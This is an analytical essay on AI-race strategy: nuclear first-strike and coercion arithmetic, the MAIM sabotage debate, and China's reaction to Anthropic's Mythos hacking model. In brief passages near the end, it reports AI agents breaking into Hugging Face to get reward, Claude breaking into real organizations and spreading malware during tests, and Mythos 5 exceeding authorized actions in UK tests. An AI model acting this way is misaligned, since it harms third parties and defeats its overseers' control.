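Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and each one that lands kills 200,000 people. American interceptors can stop 10, and civil protection halves the deaths, which is a generous assumption.

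| What the first strike and interceptors do | Warheads that land | Deaths without civil protection | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike destroys 80%, interceptors stop 10 | 110 | 22 million | 11 million |
| Strike destroys 98%, no interceptors | 12 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Strike destroys 98%, interceptors stop 10 | 2 | 400,000 | 200,000 |

If a first strike destroys 80 percent of the rival's warheads, civil protection saves 11 million people, but no sane leader would start a war that still killed another 11 million. If the strike destroys 98 percent, the same interceptors and civil protection reduce the deaths from 2.4 million to 200,000. A leader who thought war was coming anyway might strike first because of that difference.

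Scholars and policymakers have long disagreed about whether weakening a rival's power to retaliate would be decisive. Winter-Levy says that most academic specialists see little value in destroying 90 percent of an arsenal, since the rest would still devastate the attacker. Bundy would have considered even two lost cities far too many, but American policymakers have long assumed that losing two is very different from losing twenty.

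Even on the official view, civil protection contributes the least to reducing deaths. In the example, destroying 98 percent of the warheads instead of 80 percent reduces deaths by a factor of 55, from 22 million to 400,000. After the more thorough strike, interceptors reduce deaths by a factor of six and civil protection by a factor of two. Patches and vaccines would contribute much less against a nuclear attack. A rival worried about this combination should care most about the other side's ability to find its weapons, and then about interceptors.

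If the United States secured its power grids against Chinese hackers, China would lose bargaining power, but its survival would not be in danger as long as it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI had made China's missiles and submarines easy to find, however, access to those grids might be one of its few remaining ways to hurt an attacker, and American repairs would remove it. Chinese leaders could then reasonably object even to security work on hospitals and waterworks that would be harmless today.

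A rival's leaders might not know whether the United States could use AI to find their missile launchers, so they would have to guess from what they could see. They could infer little from repaired utilities, since peaceful countries repair theirs too. A sudden increase in interceptors would be a better clue, because a shield that can stop only a few missiles is much more useful to a country that can destroy the rest before launch. But the United States would also want such a shield against North Korea.

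## Would resilience steady an AI race or help one side win it?

A state that fears its rival's AI can add missiles, but it can also try to wreck the AI project itself. The obvious targets are the data centers where companies train their models, and American strategists disagree about whether the United States should protect them. Mazarr would disperse and harden them as part of a broad program of national resilience. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for leaving them open to sabotage. Both sides cite the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed.

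### Two strategies

Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he admits promises alone would not remove either side's fears. The United States would also watch foreign AI programs closely, learn to trace attacks to their source, and invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

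Mazarr's proposal centers on resilience. AI companies would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate their facilities so that no attacker could destroy them all. The country would secure its infrastructure, train its people, and prepare to run essential services with damaged systems. Mazarr wants each side to be confident that the other could not use AI to dominate it suddenly. He compares this to the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War, which in his view kept the peace because neither superpower could launch a successful first strike.

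The comparison is loose in one respect, because a backup water supply can't be used to retaliate as a missile in a silo can. Civil resilience supports retaliation only indirectly, by keeping a government and its armed forces working long enough to respond. Otherwise it deters by denial, which means making an attack less rewarding.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is similar. They present it as a way to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, whatever course the transition takes, rather than a way to win the race or slow it down. But the strategy also includes developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military power, and a rival might find those harder to accept than backup generators.

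Hendrycks and colleagues make a darker prediction, that a state close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would terrify its rivals into sabotage. The rivals might secretly spoil a training run, attack a data center's computers, or bomb the building. If every government expects this, none may dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, they wrote that the United States, too, might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China were about to build superintelligence first.

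MAIM works only if sabotage is possible, so its advocates want governments to avoid hardening their AI projects too much. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this restraint to the ABM Treaty, in which each superpower agreed to stay exposed to the other's missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are already exposed because the largest data centers give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company could otherwise spend on better AI.

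Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They warn that a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects would make panic more likely.

The inference about intentions is doubtful, because hardening reveals hostile intent only if peaceful states would seldom do it. Any company with a valuable model has reason to keep out thieves and foreign spies. The threat of sabotage gives a peaceful state one more reason to harden its data centers, so the more seriously governments took MAIM, the less a rival's hardening would reveal. Moving a huge training center under a mountain would still reveal more than better passwords, because it is very expensive and protects mainly against bombs.

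Hendrycks and his co-authors support some forms of resilience. They argued in TIME that the United States should build more resilient supply chains for computing power, and they called its reliance on Taiwan for chips "a glaring vulnerability." This is hard to reconcile with MAIM, since a fragile chip supply is one of the weaknesses that make AI projects easy to disrupt. An American chip industry that could survive the loss of Taiwan would help protect the economy, but it would also make it harder for China to stop an American AI project.

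### The RAND critique and the reply

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, published the best-known criticism of MAIM. They argued that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," which could create a hair-trigger balance.

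AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways that monitoring a rival's AI development could fail. A government might miss an advance until it was too late, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project anyway, so if sabotage would destroy only the project, the state might as well race. The threat deters only if sabotage would bring further harm, such as a wider war, which the saboteur would suffer too.

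Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Even without MAIM, they argued, governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, and poor information would make them jumpy. Talks about red lines, inspections, and a recognized ladder from mild to severe sabotage would reduce the danger. They propose a red line at "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. They also argue that vague red lines can still deter, citing vague American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack.

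Their answer on deterrence is weaker. They say that MAIM can help even if a rival races on, since the rival would have to spend heavily on hardening and might choose less risky research methods. Here they treat hardening as a useful burden on a rival, but elsewhere they treat it as proof of bad intentions. A government that followed both parts of the advice would threaten its rival's data centers, watch the rival protect them, and conclude that the rival was hostile.

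They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They accept that threatening a preemptive attack differs from Cold War deterrence, which threatened retaliation, and say MAIM never depended on retaliation. Mazarr later objected to MAIM because of this difference, writing that it reverses the logic of the Cold War. The comparison with Iran is also weak, because China could answer an American strike with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

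Delaney separates the claim that governments will behave as MAIM predicts from the claim that they should, which the debate often confuses. For the prediction to hold, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, China must delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and the United States must back down. Delaney puts the chances of these at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones, for a combined chance of about 25 percent. The numbers are one analyst's judgment, but they illustrate that MAIM could fail at several points. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay written with Delaney, doubts the first condition, in part because the two countries' AI seemed only months apart.

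*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support to each camp. In its game models, mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect, but preemptive strikes reduced stability, as the RAND critics had feared. Conditions for cooperation could emerge when Root added dangers that both players shared, such as AI misuse and loss of control.

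### Is a data center a silo or a city?

In the Cold War theory, protecting a missile silo steadied the balance, while shielding a city upset it. Mazarr treats data centers like silos. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a protected AI project as closer to a shielded city, because its owner could become safe from everyone else.

The right comparison depends on what the AI is for. Suppose China attacked American power companies through their networks. AI systems in American data centers would help find the intruders, restore service and strike back. If an attacker could knock out those data centers in the first hour, it would have a strong reason to try, and protecting them would remove that reason. When AI is a means of retaliation, protecting its data centers is like protecting missile silos.

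Now suppose the same data center is training a model that could design weapons able to disarm China. Protecting it would give the United States time to finish training the model. AI would then be a means of conquest, and the protected data center would be more threatening than a shielded city, because shielding a city only helps a country survive a war it starts.

Missile silos were similarly ambiguous, because a protected missile can also be fired first. Protecting silos was stabilizing mainly because both superpowers could do it, which left each with enough missiles to retaliate. Hardened American data centers would likewise be reassuring only if China kept some means of retaliation that American AI could not destroy.

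A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how these two kinds of protection differ. It gives the smallest prize, V*, that would tempt a state to launch a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's loss from acting at all. If I is 10, D is 1,000, and the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth at least 1,020. If the defender hides its missiles so well that the chance falls to one in ten, the prize must be worth at least 9,100. But if the chance stays even and the attacker halves the damage from retaliation by protecting its own society, a prize of 520 is enough.

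*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that an AGI race is not restrained by the threat of retaliation. If one country holds back, the other may still build a disastrous AI, so waiting does not make anyone safer. In the model, the severity of the disaster therefore has no effect on how large a prize it takes to tempt a country into deploying AGI. MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing penalty. Mazarr's approach instead aims to make AGI less useful for dominating others.

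Governments could harden the computers that run hospitals, power grids and military communications while leaving the largest training centers visible and somewhat exposed. This would be difficult to enforce, because similar chips can both train models and run them.

Mueller wrote in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he thought many resilience measures threatened nobody, and that most ways of protecting an AI industry gave it little offensive power. He also doubted that the United States could make itself reassuringly vulnerable, because its AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly private. Mazarr's plan faces a political obstacle too, since many AI companies would resist the inefficiency that comes with resilience.

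The strongest argument against hardening is that it could leave rivals with only more violent ways to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a rival that still wanted to stop them would have only missiles left. The paper calls this situation dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained race might therefore choose not to give AI companies the highest level of cybersecurity. They might also want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

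Mazarr could answer that a rival without quiet options would probably do nothing, because firing missiles at the United States risks nuclear war. That is probably right for a rival that is only worried about falling behind, but less certain for one that expects to lose its independence.

### A coercion example

An example with invented numbers shows how resilience could either steady a rivalry or help one side win it. Suppose a country that leads in AI could gain 100 by coercing its rival, for example by threatening to shut down the rival's power grids unless it gave up some territory. The rival would retaliate with its own cyberattacks, and the leader would lose 120 from them. Coercion would therefore leave the leader with a net loss of 20, so it does nothing.

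Resilience can then halve what either country loses in an attack. If only the leader builds it, the leader loses 60 instead of 120 when the rival retaliates. If the rival builds it, the leader gains 50 from its threats instead of 100.

| Who is protected | Leader's gain from coercion | Leader's loss to retaliation | Result for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| Only the leader | 100 | 60 | +40 |
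| Only the rival | 50 | 120 | −70 |
| Both | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Only the leader, but the rival can add nuclear retaliation costing 200 | 100 | 260 | −160 |

The leader in an AI race gains from coercion only when it alone is protected. Patches and backups would therefore make the leader dangerous if its rival lacked them, but they make the rivalry safer when both sides have them.

Mutual protection only partly restores the original balance. The leader loses 20 from coercion when neither side is protected, but only 10 when both are. If the leader's defenses were slightly better than its rival's, and cut its losses by 60 percent instead of half, it would lose 48 to retaliation and coercion would bring it a net gain of 2. Glaser similarly argued that very good missile defenses would make the nuclear balance sensitive to small changes.

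Nuclear retaliation removes most of the problem. Resilience against cyberattacks does little to reduce the damage from a nuclear attack, so the leader would lose 100 by coercing its rival even if its networks were perfectly secure. As long as the rival is sure to retaliate and its weapons can survive, no amount of patching makes coercion pay. (Whether AI could destroy those weapons first is a separate question.)

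The rival might not retaliate, though, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a trade concession. With only the leader protected, coercion gains the leader 40 before counting the risk of nuclear retaliation. The leader would lose 200 in a nuclear response, so it is deterred only if it thinks the chance of one is above 20 percent. The chance would probably be that high if a demand threatened the rival's survival. It might not be for a smaller demand, so one-sided resilience could give the leader some extra power to bully the rival over lesser issues.

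The order in which the countries build their defenses also matters. If the rival protects itself first, coercion is never worthwhile, even after the leader catches up, but if the leader goes first, coercion is worthwhile for a time. Unfortunately, the leader is more likely to go first, since it tends to have more money and better AI for finding flaws in its own software.

Resilience could also help one side win in the way Jackson described, by letting a country that lost the race to advanced AI overtake the winner later. Jackson adds, in a study for RAND, that this matters more as AI accidents get worse. If AI causes only small problems, resilience mainly protects profits, but if failures spread through infrastructure and supply chains, resilience could decide whether a state keeps functioning. Winning this way is less frightening because the winner suffers less harm rather than imposing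 more. Resilience may even calm the race, since a country that can catch up later has less reason to panic about coming second.

### Striking before the protection is finished

In the example, a rival that sees the leader building defenses can predict that it will be coerced once they are complete, so it may attack while it still can. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if coerced and 50 from retaliation if it sabotaged the leader's AI project, and that sabotage has an 80 percent chance of preventing the coercion. The rival's expected loss is 70 from sabotage (50, plus a one-in-five chance of losing another 100) and 100 from waiting, so it attacks.

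Once the leader has hardened its data centers, sabotage might work only 30 percent of the time. The rival would then lose 120 on average by attempting it, so it would do better to wait. Finished defenses discourage an attack, but while construction is slow and visible, the rival can see its chance to attack disappearing. If the rival expects to protect itself in time, or trusts its nuclear weapons to prevent coercion, it loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to attack.

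This is the logic of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Mueller cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example of launching a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race could conceivably feel as desperate.

There are good reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival to stop its AI program. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's program. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think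 a state might take such a risk again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

A lagging state may also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, copy it through espionage, and then put it to better use. An attack would disrupt this plan. Delaney similarly argues that if China could keep stealing American models even during very rapid progress, it might never fall far enough behind to need an attack.

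This creates a problem for one of the most ordinary forms of hardening, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained AI model). IFP, an American think tank, recommends that defense and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines for weights and test those guidelines in a government facility. Good security would keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. It would also block a lagging state that expected to catch up by stealing them. The weights are still worth guarding, but a measure aimed at criminals and terrorists could increase a rival state's fear of permanent defeat.

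The leading state may be more likely to strike than the lagging one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, compared three scenarios and judged war unlikely overall. It found attacks relatively more likely when a state wanted to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wanted to prevent another state's. A leader that already had AGI would presumably have better weapons and less to fear. If its society were also well protected, attacking the second-place country's data centers would look even less risky.

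This finding supports dispersing and hardening AI facilities in the lagging country, since that would make a monopoly harder to enforce. It also weakens the case for treating such hardening as a sign of aggression, because the lagging country might bury its data centers out of fear of the leader.

### How gradual is AI progress?

Mazarr's strategy assumes that superintelligence will come through "a thousand incremental steps." He expects AI to improve unevenly across fields, and he thinks many advantages will take years to exploit. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could seize control, and both countries would have time to build defenses. He acknowledges that a single, profound threshold would change his view.

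One of his predictions has held up well. Early in 2026, he wrote that the first of a long chain of AI-empowered dangers might appear within months, including harm that AI systems caused without being told to. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules to get a reward. No foreign government was responsible, and sabotaging Chinese data centers would not have prevented it. Incidents like this are a reason to spend on resilience, whatever happens between the great powers.

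The evidence on speed is less favorable to him. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to building new AI. They cited a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if companies kept expanding it without agreeing to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

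Some policy analysts now take the automation of AI research seriously. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* refers to "further automation" of this research, which treats partial automation as a fact. It recommends that the government specify in advance when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, although it says that substantial uncertainty remains. Such a specification would be close to the threshold that Mazarr thought would not appear.

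AI research could speed up a great deal without giving a country sudden military power. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who wrote another chapter in the same volume as Mueller, points out that turning even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into weapons requires factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions. Armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. Mazarr's claims about uneven progress and slow adoption therefore look stronger than his claim about the pace of AI.

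Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A sudden lead in AI research might give a country much better hacking tools within weeks, long before it had new missiles or interceptors. This supports Mazarr's kind of resilience even if he is wrong about gradual progress, since secure networks and good backups protect against this advantage. But they take a long time to put in place. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence. A country could fix a good deal of software in that time, but it could not rebuild its power grid or move its data centers. If it began this work only when the danger was obvious, most of it would be finished too late, and the work might look like preparation for a confrontation.

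Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that gradual progress is also dangerous, because the riskiest time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed is the problem, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Mazarr's emphasis on intelligence gathering partly addresses Kreps's concern, but better intelligence about a rival's AI also makes it easier to choose targets.

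The Noahpinion recommendations include a way to slow the most alarming work without attacking anyone. If automated research crossed a severe-risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest projects to safety or the wider use of existing AI. This would restrain the same activity that Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to threaten with sabotage. It would reassure China only if China could tell that the companies had slowed down, which becomes harder as their facilities become more secure and dispersed.

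## How has China reacted to American AI-based defenses?

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld it from public sale and gave it to selected organizations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a similar tool. This is the largest test so far of how a rival reacts to an AI-based defense, although the model behind the defense could also be used for attacks.

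### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven first partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also received access to Mythos, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control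 of a machine.

The announcement was partly about national rivalry. It listed China among the countries behind state-sponsored attacks on infrastructure and called Mythos another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology." Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

According to a May 22 update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. The maintainers, often volunteers, had fixed 75, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

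By July, participants had confirmed at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026). Far fewer repairs are on the public record. In September, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 fixes against 26,153 findings claimed by Anthropic. By November, the number of fixes had reached only 217, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). This count must leave out many repairs that companies made to their own products, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Even so, a great many flaws in open-source software probably remain unfixed.

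### Who can use Mythos

On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Citing the Financial Times, Business Today (2026) listed NATO, Samsung and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the organizations, and Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but not China, among the countries.

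Ten days later, the American government restricted access to two models that Anthropic had just released: Mythos 5, for selected organizations, and Fable 5, a public version that blocks most work related to hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered it to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

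Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but there may have been another reason for the export controls on the company. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese report relaying the American outlet Semafor, mentions suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Anthropic's models.

The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Mythos 5 went first to selected American organizations, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic would work with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The June order thus gave Washington influence over which foreigners could use the strongest version of this defense.

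Access has widened a good deal since then. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers without direct access to Mythos could have it scan their code and suggest repairs. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three levels of access for security professionals who passed the company's checks. By December, approved customers could use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's cloud service for American government work.

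Chinese customers are still excluded. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that rules that took effect on November 12 bar people and businesses in China, and overseas companies controlled from China, from using any Claude model. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and other Chinese companies had gained access to ordinary Claude models through overseas entities and cloud services, though this does not mean they had access to Mythos.

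### The first reactions

Much of the early Chinese commentary was friendly. Claude is nicknamed "anti-China AI" in China because of Anthropic's hostility to the Chinese government, but many Chinese programmers like it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from the first days, found few observers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model.

Several Chinese commentators approved of the decision not to release Mythos. A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, explained the reasoning sympathetically: publicizing the danger would push people to improve their defenses, while releasing the model could set off a chain of disasters. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether this judgment was right. A Chinese security researcher told the outlet X.PIN that Mythos could let people with almost no skill carry out serious attacks, so it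 made sense for large companies to check their systems first.

A Chinese electronics trade newspaper, 中国电子报 (2026), reported that people in the industry called Mythos a "nuclear-grade" cyber model. Yet it described Project Glasswing as putting defense first and keeping the model away from hackers. It predicted that Mythos would pressure China's security industry but also speed up its adoption of AI, and that Chinese companies with their own security models would profit.

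Founder Park, a GeekPark offshoot for entrepreneurs, was more cynical. It imagined Anthropic deciding whom to protect based on how much they paid and how closely they shared its values. "Collecting protection money makes money too," it wrote, in ChinaTalk's translation. It also worried that if the best models were no longer for sale, weaker laboratories would struggle even to learn how those models worked.

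Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC made the most detailed complaint. They argued that Glasswing's partners would share tools and findings and improve quickly, while Chinese security companies would have to develop everything alone. They also pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. The analysts expected that without the findings or advice on repairs, these organizations would spend more on security and stay vulnerable for longer.

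The second complaint is only partly right. When Mythos finds a flaw in Linux, Anthropic reports it to the maintainers, who publish a repaired version that anyone can install, so Chinese users benefit from many of the repairs. But a partner that learns of a flaw early may be able to protect itself before the public repair is ready, and Chinese companies cannot use Mythos to check software that only they maintain. Slow repairs make the first disadvantage worse, because Americans may know about a flaw for months while Chinese users don't.

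### A refused request and an official warning

At a closed-door meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the company's AI model Mythos, and they refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing The New York Times, reports that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council. Although the meeting was unofficial, American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

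This is weak evidence about Chinese intentions, because a government would ask for Mythos whether it wanted to repair its own hospitals and power grids, break into other countries' systems, or copy the model. The White House's alarm shows that American officials, too, saw the tool as dangerous in a rival's hands.

On June 4, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, made a more political version of IDC's complaint. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) accused Anthropic of creating an "exclusive AI club" to preserve American leadership. Li wrote that models like Mythos could penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defense systems, and that China would face grave security threats if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards. Li recommended that China develop technology it controls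 itself.

Chinese officials were reportedly more worried in private than their public praise for open AI suggested. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon and resented that the company denied China access even for ordinary purposes. They were drafting responses in case Washington acted first, such as sanctioning American AI companies or adding them to a list of restricted foreign firms. These measures would have little effect on Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

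Chen Yixin seems to have been the first senior official to name the model in public. As minister of state security, he runs China's main civilian intelligence and secret police agency. On September 13, the journal of China's internet regulator published his article on six risks of AI. In it, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find software flaws and develop malicious software (Stan 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He wrote that this brought serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

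Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find large numbers of flaws, link them into attacks automatically, and complete complicated break-ins. His warning was about what the models could do, much as Cold War planners worried about what the other side's weapons might do. He listed this risk second, after the risk that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread rumors and harmful information, which he presented as a direct threat to China's political system.

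Later official statements have been milder. On October 9, after the United States seized internet domains that it said helped Chinese hackers, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of double standards. But she also called cybersecurity a shared concern and asked for dialogue on equal terms, according to China Daily's *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* (2026). On November 4 she rejected a British warning about Chinese hackers' use of AI. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) quotes her as saying that all countries face cyber risks from AI and that the United Nations should develop new rules for them. Neither statement named Mythos. Beijing may have wanted to protect the US-China channel on AI that opened in September, or the subject may not have come up.

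### China's own program

Chinese companies have responded mainly by building similar tools. In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era. According to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026), he said China needed its own system for attack and defense, and he promoted his company's version.

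One part of that system, TuLongFeng, searches for flaws and simulates break-ins, and the other, YiTianZhen, monitors a network and tries to isolate and stop attacks. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes several related efforts. An alliance of technology companies and state-backed bodies is trying to make Chinese software products work together. Eight universities have joined with Huawei, Alibaba and the security company QiAnXin to train specialists, who will practice on a new range for simulated cyber warfare. Xidian University has released an AI model for encryption research and for closing security holes.

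Competition from Chinese AI developers came quickly. TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that by late June security researchers had found a new model from Zhipu matched Mythos at some tasks in finding software flaws. Hong Kong columnist Alex Lo argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (2026) that cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models would draw the world's attention to open Chinese ones.

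The timing is a reason for caution about treating this as a simple case of action and reaction. 360 presented its system only about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the company had probably started work before the announcement. Zhou also had a product to sell. Soviet weapons designers had similarly used Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative to win money for projects they already wanted. Mythos probably sped up the Chinese program and made it easier to justify, but China already had plenty of reasons to use AI in cyber operations. Martin cites documents leaked earlier in the year that seem to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure.

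360 later found another reason for its product, TuLongFeng. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests, after testers accidentally left an internet connection open. Claude had also uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded it. The next day, a Chinese news report, 环球网's *360升级“中国版Mythos”图龙锋，应对AI攻防新风险* (2026), covered the incident alongside 360's upgrade of TuLongFeng.

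China's response was partly defensive, which is how Brennan had hoped the Soviets would respond to an American missile defense. But unlike an interceptor, which cannot destroy a city, an AI tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. If both countries build such tools, each will be better protected and better able to attack.

### Four possible grievances

"China objects to Mythos" could mean at least four things, and Chinese sources do not voice them equally:

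| Possible grievance | Who voices it |
|---|---|
| Mythos could help someone attack China | Chen, Li, Zhou, IDC's analysts, and the officials in Bloomberg's report |
| China cannot use Mythos | Li, IDC's analysts and the same officials; Chen criticizes closed AI systems in general |
| Chinese systems stay exposed to known flaws for longer | IDC's analysts |
| American systems become harder to attack | None of these sources |

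The fear of attack is the best documented. Chen voiced it publicly, and Bloomberg's sources said officials expressed it in private. Both may have had ulterior motives, since a security minister's job is to warn of threats, and Bloomberg's report appeared a few weeks before President Xi was due to visit the United States. But the fear is reasonable. IT之家's *消息称美机构采用Anthropic Mythos模型对政府软件开展安全审计* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Axios, reported that the NSA had used Mythos since April, and the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

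China could also be harmed by accident, even if no American agency aimed Mythos 5 at it. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 43 experiments with the model's hacking abilities. In nine of them, the model went beyond what the testers had authorized, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI guidance, which treats loss of control as a core risk.

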